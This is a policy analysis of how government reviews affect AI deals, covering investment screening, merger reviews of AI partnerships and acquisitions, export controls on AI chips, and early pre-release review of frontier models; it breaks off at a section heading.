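In 2025, CFIUS approved ten withdrawals in which the parties then abandoned the deal. In seven of these cases, the committee had found no adequate safeguards or the parties had rejected the ones it proposed. The parties abandoned the other three for "commercial reasons", which could include a buyer's financing running out during the review. In Britain, companies withdrew from four deals that the government had called in for review in the year to March 2026, down from 11 three years earlier.

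Nobody can count the deals that companies never propose because they expect a refusal or a long wait. Macfarlanes calculates that 1 per cent of all British government reviews in 2025–26 ended with the deal blocked, abandoned or subject to conditions, down from 3.4 per cent in 2022–23. The firm suggests that companies may have become reluctant to attempt risky deals, which would mean that the system is working as a deterrent, or that the rules now catch too many harmless deals, which would mean that it is wasting time.

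Other deals go ahead without the required filing. British officials identified 60 such offences in 2024–25 and imposed no penalties, but asked the companies for assurances that they would not reoffend. The American merger agencies received 31 late filings for completed deals in fiscal year 2025. Neither figure includes missed filings that nobody noticed.

### How many of the deals involve AI

The British annual report for 2024–25 links AI to 29 per cent of the 35 called-in cases that ended without an order, or about ten deals. A deal can belong to several sectors, so AI may not have been the reason for the call-in. Travers Smith's list of sectors for the nine final orders of 2025–26 does not include AI, though three of the orders concerned data infrastructure. These numbers are very small, but they are consistent with officials examining AI deals closely and then usually allowing them.

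CFIUS sorts its filings by standard industry codes, which have no category for AI, so its tables don't show whether AI cases take longer than others. Its 2025 notices include 20 for computer systems design and 17 for semiconductors and other electronic components, up from four in 2024.

### What companies say about uncertainty

According to the British government's March 2026 statement on the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, many respondents to its 2025 consultation complained that the definition of AI was too broad or too technical, and most wanted clearer guidance on the whole sector list. The respondents had an interest in saying this, because a narrower list would save companies filings and legal fees, while the public would bear the harm from a missed threat. Still, 12 companies failed to file a mandatory notification, which suggests that some of the confusion is real.

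Companies' actions may be better evidence than their consultation responses. They sent the British government 147 voluntary notifications in the year to March 2026, and 89 of the 140 CFIUS declarations in 2025 were also voluntary. These buyers accepted a wait and legal fees that the law did not require, presumably because they feared a later intervention more. The counts leave out start-ups that couldn't afford to file and took the risk.

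### Fast tracks

The CFIUS declaration is the fast track with the longest record. The committee cleared only two of the first 20 declarations, in 2018, but 78 per cent in 2024 and 66 per cent in 2025. A declaration can save a lot of time for a deal that would otherwise need a full notice. But the committee asked for a full notice in 26 per cent of the 2025 cases, and those companies had to start again after a month. They had also waited an average of almost seven days for the committee to accept the declaration.

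The Treasury launched a pilot of its known-investor programme in 2025, but the CFIUS annual report gives no results for it, including the number of investors or the days saved. In July 2026 the Treasury opened a new filing portal, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026). If the pilot works, more first-stage reviews should close well before day 45, which almost none did in 2025.

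The British government plans to exempt some internal reorganisations, but Macfarlanes doubts that this will offset the extra filings it expects from the revised sector list. Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025/26 Annual Report Published* says that notifications grew by 46 per cent over two years, even though the government was trying to reduce the burden on business.

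## Mergers and investments in AI companies

The records of individual AI deals sometimes show why a review was slow or never started, which agency statistics rarely do. In several of these deals, the longest wait came before any statutory time limit began to run, or the date that decided the outcome was set by the companies' contract rather than by law.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2019 and expanded the partnership several times without buying the company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reappointed him within days. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* mentions suggestions at the time that Microsoft may have played an important role in his return.

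According to the timetable in *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), Britain's merger authority, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), invited comments on 8 December 2023 on whether the partnership, or any change to it, had created a "relevant merger situation". Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA cannot investigate a deal as a merger without this trigger. Comments closed on 3 January 2024. The CMA formally launched its inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced the next day that the partnership did not qualify.

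The first stage of a British merger review is limited to 40 working days, counted from the start of the formal inquiry. In this case, officials spent 452 days on the question before the formal inquiry began and one more day after that.

British merger law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control, and a controlling interest. A move to a higher level can count as a new merger. The CMA accepted that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so it had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. It concluded that Microsoft had not, and published its full decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), on 15 April 2025.

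Macfarlanes thought the March announcement left it unclear why a question of jurisdiction had taken 15 months. The firm found two reasons in the full decision. Officials had reviewed large volumes of the companies' internal documents, and the partnership had changed in important ways during that review. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing capacity and kept only a right of first refusal on new capacity. The CMA says its decision takes recent developments into account and concerns the partnership "in its current form".

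When a partnership keeps changing, officials have a reason to wait for the next change before judging it. The companies also have a reason to loosen their ties while officials are watching, although nobody has shown that this is why Microsoft and OpenAI loosened theirs. A deadline for deciding on jurisdiction would have forced an earlier and perhaps different decision, because the partnership was closer then.

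The partnership continued during the delay because Microsoft had no purchase to complete and could keep investing. But the companies had no assurance that the authority would not intervene in their arrangements. If Microsoft had gained control, it could have used that control for more than a year before an in-depth review began.

The authority was faster with three other partnerships between a large technology company and a model developer.

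| Partnership | Comments invited | Decision | Why the authority had no jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | April 2024 | May 2024 | No material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | April 2024 | September 2024 | Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | July 2024 | November 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | December 2023 | March 2025 | No move to a higher level of control |

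Microsoft's investment in Mistral, a French developer, was only about €15 million, and officials needed little more than three weeks to conclude that it gave Microsoft no material influence. They did not have to decide how much influence Amazon had over Anthropic, because that partnership failed the size tests. Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million, and the two companies together did not have a 25 per cent share of any relevant British supply. Numerical tests can avoid long arguments about influence, but the Amazon decision still took five months, and the statutory time limit applied only to the last seven weeks.

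### Nvidia and Run:ai

In April 2024 Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software divides a pool of chips among many computing jobs. According to the European Commission's explanation in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, the purchase fell below the EU's turnover thresholds because Run:ai's revenues were negligible. The Italian competition authority used its power to call in deals that fall below the Italian thresholds but may pose concrete risks to competition. Nvidia then had to notify the purchase in Italy, and Italy asked the Commission to take over the case.

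The Commission accepted jurisdiction over the case on 31 October 2024 and cleared the purchase without conditions seven weeks later, on 20 December. The companies had already waited more than six months for the Commission to take the case.

Weil's *Catch me if you can* identifies this as the first such referral the Commission accepted after the EU's highest court restricted the practice in September 2024. That judgment concerned the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, which develops cancer tests. The Commission had encouraged national authorities to refer the deal even though they had no power to review it under their own laws, which the court held it could not do. Italy, by contrast, could review the Run:ai deal under its call-in law.

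Nvidia sued on 10 January 2025, even though it had won clearance three weeks earlier. It asked the General Court to annul the Commission's decision to accept the referral, according to the official notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The first of its two arguments is that the Commission misread the referral article and breached the Illumina judgment. The case still appears to be pending.

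A victory would change little for Nvidia's completed purchase of Run:ai, but it could matter a great deal for Nvidia's next small purchase. If a national call-in is enough to support a referral, every EU country that adopts a call-in power could refer such deals to the European Commission. These reviews would be harder for buyers to predict, because they would depend on whether a national official suspects a risk rather than on turnover, which buyers can calculate. However, turnover would not have shown how useful Run:ai's software was to the leading chip maker's customers. Even without referrals, Italy could still review such deals itself, as could any other country with a similar law. Nvidia might then face several national reviews with different timetables, which referrals are supposed to prevent.

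### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A large company can obtain much of what makes a start-up valuable without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, and paid for a licence to its models. Inflection continued to exist, and its shareholders kept their shares.

American merger law requires companies to notify the government of purchases of voting shares or assets. A non-exclusive licence does not normally count as a purchase of assets, and neither does hiring people. If the companies have nothing to notify, no waiting period starts, and the staff can move at once. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2024 that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured its deal with Inflection AI to avoid a merger review.

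British law uses a broader test, which is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct. In September 2024 the CMA concluded that Inflection's team, with its know-how and the licence, counted as an enterprise. The CMA therefore had jurisdiction, but it cleared the deal at the first stage because Inflection had been a weak competitor. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Cartel Office also decided that hiring a team in this way could amount to a merger, but it could not review the deal because Inflection had done hardly any business in Germany.

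Both authorities decided after the staff had started work at Microsoft. If they had found a serious problem, the usual remedies would have been hard to apply. An authority can order a company to sell a factory, but it can hardly order engineers to return to a former employer. The start-up may also have changed its business by then.

Nvidia made a much larger deal of this type with Groq, which designs chips for running trained models. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* describes it as a 2025 agreement to license Groq's technology and hire its engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* says that Nvidia bought Groq for $20 billion that December and brought over key members of the team, including the chief executive. Groq announced a non-exclusive licence and said that it would continue as an independent company.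 Mint's description is legally more accurate, but Tom's Hardware's may be closer to how customers and competitors experienced the deal.

The US Department of Justice has since asked about the Groq deal, though apparently not in a merger review. Mint, citing Reuters, says officials looked at it as part of a wider investigation into Nvidia's business practices. They have explored whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of its AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. That question concerns Nvidia's sales practices after the deal, and answering it would not settle whether Nvidia should have been allowed to make the deal.

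American officials could try to treat such a licence as a disguised purchase, because the notification rules apply to the substance of a deal when companies structure it to avoid notification. Officials would have to prove that the companies chose a licence for that purpose, and companies have other reasons to choose one. A buyer may want the engineers and technology but not the start-up's debts, leases and lawsuits. A start-up that is short of money may lose its engineers if it has to wait six months for officials to decide.

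The companies also give up the benefit of a deadline when they avoid notification. Officials have no time limit for investigating business conduct, so Nvidia could be answering questions about Groq for years.

### GlobalWafers and Siltronic

Merger contracts also have deadlines, and a deal can fail if one passes before the government finishes its review. The Taiwanese company GlobalWafers agreed in December 2020 to take over Siltronic of Munich for about €4.35 billion. Both make silicon wafers, the thin discs on which manufacturers build chips, including those used to train AI models. The offer would lapse if GlobalWafers did not have every approval it needed by 31 January 2022.

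The German economics ministry was reviewing GlobalWafers' proposed takeover of Siltronic under its foreign-investment rules, and China's merger authority was reviewing it separately. China approved the deal, with conditions, about ten days before the 31 January deadline. The German ministry said it could not finish its review in time, partly because it still had to study the Chinese approval. It had neither approved nor prohibited the takeover by the deadline, so the offer lapsed and GlobalWafers owed Siltronic a €50 million termination fee.

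The ministry thus stopped a large foreign takeover without issuing a prohibition or having to defend one in court. Some observers suspected that it had wanted this result, since Europe was short of chips and politicians were worried about losing chip suppliers. The late Chinese approval is also enough to explain the outcome, and the public record doesn't rule out either explanation. The companies' own contract ended the deal when the deadline passed, which in practice had the same effect as if German law had barred it.

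Siltronic and GlobalWafers had allowed almost 14 months, more than enough time for any one of the reviews, but one government wanted to see another's decision before making its own. A statutory limit in Germany does not speed up a review in Beijing. Companies with customers in many countries may need a dozen approvals, and one late decision can use up the time left for the others.

### SpaceX and Cursor

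In the summer of 2026, SpaceX completed one of the largest technology acquisitions ever, and hardly anything about its review is public. In April it announced the right to either buy Cursor, a start-up that makes an AI coding assistant, for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' work together, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger* (2026) with Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, is dated 16 June. The purchase took effect 59 days later, on 14 August, according to Mint's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

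The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* says that regulatory approval arrived on the schedule SpaceX had set out in June, but it cites no agency document. In the United States, "approval" may mean only that the 30-day waiting period ended without an objection. Fifty-nine days would be enough for that period and a few weeks to prepare the filing, but hardly enough for an in-depth review, because the companies would first have had to collect and hand over their internal documents. The agencies most likely did not issue a second request.

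The Next Web notes that Anthropic, one of the rivals the purchase was meant to help SpaceX catch, had agreed in May to pay SpaceX close to $45 billion for computing capacity. SpaceX therefore supplies a competitor of the business it was buying, and might one day gain by treating that competitor worse. Officials may have considered this and concluded that a customer worth about $15 billion a year was safe from such treatment, or they may have let the review period run out without considering it.

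The companies had also arranged to lose little by waiting. Their partnership to train models began in April, and they launched a joint model, Grok 4.5, in July, before the purchase closed. American law forbids a buyer to take control during the waiting period, but it doesn't stop independent companies from working together under a contract. An in-depth review would have delayed the change of ownership but left much of the cooperation in place.

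The merger agreement divided the risk of a refusal between buyer and seller. Durán reports in *SpaceX exercises option to buy Cursor for USD60b* that SpaceX would have owed $4 billion if the deal had failed on antitrust grounds, and $10 billion if it had collapsed in certain other circumstances. The antitrust fee was nearly 7 per cent of the price, compared with about 1 per cent in the Siltronic deal. A buyer with that much to lose will tend to answer officials promptly and offer conditions early. Few buyers could afford such a fee, so a start-up that wants protection against a long review may have to sell to one of the largest companies.

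### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, announced in September 2026, has attracted attention much earlier in the process. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish, find and download open AI models. According to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, Justice Department officials want to know whether the purchase would give Nvidia control over one of the main channels for distributing AI. Mint adds that they are examining how Nvidia could use the platform to harm its rivals.

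Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, and the department and Nvidia declined to comment. The report mentions questions but no formal second request, so it doesn't show that the purchase has moved to an in-depth review. The department routinely asks other companies for their views on proposed mergers, including many it later decides not to challenge.

Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, four to ten months after announcing it. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor had more than four times the price, but SpaceX planned from the start to complete it within about three and a half months of signing. Forecasts like these are among the few public signs of how hard a review the companies' lawyers expect, but they are rough because closing dates also depend on foreign approvals, financing and tax.

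The department had been investigating Nvidia for years when the deal was announced. The investigation began under President Biden and continued under President Trump, and it now covers Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and whether it pressured customers. Officials have re-examined older deals, including Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which the European Commission had cleared without conditions. They have also examined its December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose software helps run supercomputers.

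Officials who already know a company's business can use the first 30 days of a merger review much better than officials who don't. They also depend less on its outcome. If the waiting period for Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face expires without a decision, the wider investigation will continue and the department can return to the purchase later, so Nvidia would own the platform without a safe harbour.

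Nvidia has said that Hugging Face will continue to support a range of chip, cloud and AI providers, and it made a similar promise about open access to SchedMD's software. Such promises address the main worry about these deals as long as Nvidia keeps them, but a competitor can't do much if Nvidia breaks them. If officials finish a review in time, they can turn a promise into a condition that a court will enforce.

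Critics have accused the Trump administration of intervening politically at the Justice Department, which the administration disputes. NDTV reports no indication that the president has been involved in the Nvidia inquiry. Even if the accusation is false, it matters to a company planning a purchase because it has to guess what standard officials will apply as well as when they will decide.

### What these cases can and cannot establish

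A single case can prove that something is possible. The Microsoft inquiry showed that a British merger review can run long despite a 40-day limit, and Run:ai showed that the European Commission can review the purchase of a start-up without revenue. A table of average review times would list the Siltronic takeover as one abandoned deal and omit that a Chinese decision had held up a German one.

The same cases cannot be used to estimate how often these things happen. Regulators prohibited none of the deals described here, but that does not show that prohibitions are rare, because these deals became known for their size or for an unusual point of law. Most of them involved Nvidia or Microsoft, which can both pay lawyers for 15 months and survive losing a deal. A start-up that ran out of money during a review, or turned down a foreign investor to avoid one, would probably have left no public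 record.

Even a well-documented case doesn't show what would have happened under a different deadline. With another month, the German ministry might have approved the Siltronic takeover, or it might have asked for yet another month. To find out how often deadlines change outcomes, a researcher would need a list of all AI deals above some modest size, including licences and partnerships that nobody had to notify. The list would need to record when talks with officials began, when the review clock started and stopped, and when the contract expired. Agencies hold much of this information for the deals they review, but they have no routine way of learning about the licence-and-hire deals.

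## Sales of AI chips and computing capacity

Licence-and-hire deals escape merger review because the companies have nothing to notify. By contrast, sellers of advanced AI chips need the American government's express permission to sell to many countries, whatever the price. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export licences within the Commerce Department, makes most of these decisions.

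Officials look first at where the chips are going and who will own them. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 exporting advanced chips to about 40 countries required a licence. So did selling them to any company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. A sale to a Chinese company's Singapore office therefore needed a licence, even though a sale to a Singaporean company there did not.

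Officials may also want to know who will use the chips. A licence can set conditions on a data centre's security and customers. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have also limited how much computing capacity a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. If the deal includes foreign investment in American data centres or AI companies, CFIUS may review that part separately. Its deadlines differ from those for the licence, so one approval can come months before the other.

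### The Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. Exceptions removed most of the burden for trusted buyers. The rule placed few restrictions on the United States and 18 close allies, kept China and other embargoed countries shut out, and put everyone else in a middle tier with limits on quantity.

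The rule measured quantity in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The table converts the limits into H100s.

| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Limit | Treatment |
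|---|---|---|
| Any company, small orders | About 1,700 chips a year | No licence; not counted against the country's cap |
| The country as a whole | About 50,000 chips for 2025–2027 | Licences normally granted up to the cap, then refused |
| A country that signed a security agreement with the United States | About 100,000 chips for 2025–2027 | As above |
| An approved local data-centre operator | About 320,000 chips by 2027 | No licence for each shipment |
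| An approved American or allied cloud company | 7 per cent of its worldwide AI capacity in any one country | No licence for each shipment |

Buyers could learn more from these limits than from most export rules, because they could predict the likely decision as well as whether they had to apply. The limits were least helpful near a country's cap, because a company could calculate its own order but could not see how much of the cap its competitors had already used unless the bureau published a running total.

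Companies had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to prepare for the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. On 13 May, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Its reasons, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), were that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Countries such as India and Switzerland had resented being in the middle tier, and Nvidia had campaigned against the rule.

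The bureau stopped enforcing the rule and promised a replacement, but left the rule's text in the regulations for another 18 months. Exporters were unsure how much of the older system still applied. Mondaq (2026) reports that the bureau did not clarify until May 2026 that it had never suspended the licence requirement for overseas branches of Chinese companies. An exporter that had assumed the requirement was suspended could have been breaking the law for a year.

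### A draft that counted chips and a rule that counts customers

Early in 2026 Reuters obtained a draft replacement that scaled the review to the size of the order. According to TrendForce, orders of fewer than 1,000 chips might have needed a licence, but could qualify for an exemption if the seller monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that prevented them from joining a large cluster. For orders of up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government might have had to give assurances to the American government. For installations approaching 200,000 chips, American officials might also have inspected the site. The Commerce Department denied that it was reviving the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

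The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips need a licence. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if they file reports, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as monthly.

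Everywhere else, the main trigger is now the data centre's customers. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing capacity to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Systems used only to recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users don't count. An exporter can't avoid the rule by not asking about customers, because the bureau presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use if the data centre won't supply that information.

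A review can begin years after the chips have arrived. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can later require authorisation if their use changes. For example, if a Chinese group bought a Swedish software company that was a customer of a Norwegian data centre, the data centre might need an American licence to keep serving it.

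Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The executive order on licence timing also gives officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, so an operator that applied on the first day might not get an answer until the last. An operator that spent December finding out who owned its customers before applying could miss the deadline even if officials met theirs.

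The legal status of past deals is also uncertain. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau maintains that the older rules already covered chips that a third party bought for a Chinese company, and data centres where such a company used more than half the capacity. The bureau advises businesses that read the rules more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these claims as open to dispute.

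WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the legal authority to control rented capacity at all. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this authority. A court may have to decide whether the bureau already had the authority without the bill. Until then, a careful company has to apply for a licence even though the law may not require one.

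### From policy to shipment

The dates of three sets of sales show that a lot can happen between a political announcement and a delivery, and that a licensing deadline controls little of it.

| Step | H20 chips for China | H200 chips for China | Nvidia chips for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control imposed or deal announced | 9 April 2025: officials tell Nvidia it needs a licence | Controlled from the chip's launch | 15 May 2025: the governments announce a data-centre campus |
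| Policy eased | 14 July 2025: Nvidia says officials have promised licences, and applies | 8 December 2025: President Trump announces he will allow sales; rule in effect 15 January 2026 | 10 July 2026: approved buyers no longer need licences |
| Licences granted | From early August 2025 | For nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May 2026 | October 2025; for the Emirati company G42, November 2025 |
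| Chips shipped | About $50 million worth from August to October 2025 | None by May 2026; "minimal" exports, according to testimony in July | First delivery announced in May 2026 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just within the export limits that applied from 2023, so it could sell the chip in China until April 2025, when US officials told it by letter that it needed a licence. The company took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. Three months later officials changed their minds, and they issued licences within weeks, after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia did not receive large orders.

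The H200 is considerably more powerful. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes the January 2026 rule on exporting it to China, under which officials consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the exporter must certify, among other things, that the same chip is already on sale in the United States. Exports of each model to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

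On the same day, the government imposed a 25 per cent tariff on chips within technical limits that, according to Pillsbury, are narrow enough to single out the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The chips are made in Taiwan, so sending them to an American laboratory makes them imports, and the government can collect its 25 per cent before they go on to China.

American approval was not enough to sell either chip. China's government wants its companies to use domestic chips, and the companies know that the US government has reversed its decisions before. Automatic approval after 90 days would have done little for the H200, which was licensed in May but had still not shipped. It might have helped in the spring of 2025, when Chinese companies were eager to buy, but American officials wanted to block the sales at that time.

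### The Emirati campus

Both governments supported the UAE deal from the start, yet the first licences took nearly five months. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would develop with OpenAI, Nvidia and others, as part of a deal with investments in both countries. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* mentions American press reports of delays over the summer, while construction was already under way.

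The National's *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025) noted that the October licences covered only operators other than G42, and that nobody knew when more would follow. G42's approval came six weeks later. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reported a delivery half a year after that, almost exactly a year after the announcement.

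EnterpriseAM cites earlier reports that the UAE might receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Diffusion Rule would have capped ordinary licensed sales to the whole country at about 50,000 H100s over three years. An approved operator could have obtained more, but an individually negotiated deal was much better for a government with money and access to the President. A middle-tier country with neither might have preferred the cap because it specified a quantity.

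The July 2026 rule put the bargain into regulations. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies and companies on an approved list can receive AI chips without a licence, while everyone else in the country still needs one. Varghese, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, names OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI among the American companies that benefit. Two Emirati AI companies on the list must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status.

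This system is predictable only for those on the list. A newcomer can ask to join, and officials will assess its record and American interests case by case. The bureau expects the change to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but a single application for AI chips can be worth billions of dollars, so the number of applications is a poor measure of the trade affected.

### Why exporters and officials disagree about delay

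Delay hurts exporters most, because they cannot ship until officials approve the export. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of export applications of all kinds were stalled because of turmoil at the bureau. Chips also lose value quickly. By next year, a customer who planned a data centre around this year's model may no longer want it, and may have bought from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier.

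Security is an argument against approving chip exports automatically when a review deadline passes. The Bureau of Industry and Security says models trained on AI chips could be used to improve weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, says the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Officials cannot order chips back once they are in China. Under automatic approval, some chips would be exported only because the bureau lacked the staff to review applications in time, and exporters with doubtful customers would have a strong reason to file when the bureau was busy.

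For sales to China itself, the officials have the better argument, because a wrongly delayed sale can often go ahead later, while a wrongly approved one can do harm for as long as the chips work. If a wrongly approved sale would do 49 times as much damage as a wrongful delay, blocking undecided sales does less damage on average once more than 2 per cent of them are dangerous. The argument is weaker for sales to allies, where the dangerous share should be far lower and the exporter may lose the customer for good.

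It is also weaker for rented capacity. A data centre can cut off a customer in minutes, so officials could allow a rental while they review it and stop it if they find a problem. The customer would keep anything it had already trained, which might be a serious loss if the review took six months, but probably not if it took two weeks. The November rule makes no such distinction and requires a licence in both cases.

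### Thirty days for Congress

Some members of Congress think the problem is the President rather than slow officials. After the H200 announcement, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. It would require the administration to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and certain other countries. The licence could then go ahead unless Congress blocked the sale by joint resolution within 30 days. Mast's committee approved the bill by a wide margin in January 2026. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

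The bill follows the procedure for large arms sales, which lets Congress block a sale by joint resolution. The President can veto the resolution, so in practice Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale the President wants. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. It came closest in 1986, when the Senate fell one vote short of overriding President Reagan's veto of a resolution against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia.

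The 30 days could still be useful. Members would learn the buyer and quantity before the chips left, and administrations have sometimes changed or delayed arms sales when senior members objected informally. The exporter would wait these 30 days on top of the licensing review, for a total of 120 days if officials used all 90 of theirs. Unlike the licensing review, the added wait would have a known end, and the sale would go ahead by default.

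### Splitting an order

Any limit on quantity gives buyers a reason to split their orders. Arms sales are again the nearest precedent, because the government must notify Congress only of sales above a certain value. The State Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the department had approved 4,221 transfers below that value to Saudi Arabia and the UAE since January 2017, worth an estimated $11.2 billion in total. Congress had no formal chance to object to these transfers. Many were probably routine orders for parts and ammunition, and the total doesn't prove that anyone split a sale.

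Suppose a cloud company in Chile wanted 5,000 H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s. Under the Diffusion Rule, a single order would have needed a licence and used a tenth of Chile's cap. Three separately owned companies could have ordered 1,667 each without needing a licence or using any of the cap. The limit on unlicensed orders applied to each company's yearly total, so it would have covered a company that placed many small orders, but three companies with a private agreement to pool their chips would have been much harder to spot.

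The leaked draft would have made splitting a purchase into smaller orders less rewarding. Six orders of about 830 chips each might have qualified for the small-order exemption, but the required software would have prevented the buyer from connecting the chips into one large machine. That would address officials' actual concern, but only if the buyer couldn't remove the software.

Under the November rule, the Chilean company can order as many chips as it likes as long as it doesn't rent too many to Chinese companies. All 5,000 chips would provide about 79 million TPP, more than six times the threshold. The rule adds up capacity across data centres that are linked to work as one, so dividing the chips among seven linked sites would not reduce the total. If the sites were not linked, each would provide about 11 million TPP and stay below the threshold. The customer would then have trouble training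 one large model on them, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. It could still run finished models for its own users, which needs much less coordination between chips.

Law firms currently describe the threshold differently. Katten refers to capacity provided to a single restricted company, while Holland & Knight refers to restricted companies in the plural. A data centre with twenty small Chinese customers could be well under the limit on Katten's reading and far over it on Holland & Knight's. Morrison Foerster expects how capacity is added up to be a main subject of the public comments. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing operators must have their licences.

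Buyers willing to lie have simpler ways to avoid review than splitting orders. On the day President Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department revealed an investigation into a network that had used false labels and paperwork to export, or try to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. A lower threshold would not have caught those shipments, because the sellers never applied for a licence.

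## Government review of frontier models before release

An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited AI developers to show the American government their most capable models before release. Ten days later the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses chip exports, used its export powers to take two models off the market. Congress has passed no law on the subject, so outsiders have had to work out how these reviews operate from the order's text, company announcements, press reports and a lawsuit.

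### From 90 days to 30

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By the spring, officials were considering some form of vetting, and they briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. In May President Trump rejected a version that would have given the government 90 days with each model, while companies reportedly wanted 14. The order he signed in June allows "up to 30 days".

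These figures look more like negotiating positions than estimates of how long testing takes. For a developer that replaces its best model every six months, a 90-day review would have taken up half that time. A voluntary review also fails if the leading developers don't take part, which gave them some bargaining power. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House wanted AI chief executives at the signing ceremony, and interprets this as a sign that the White House considered their support central to the plan.

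### What section 3 of the order says

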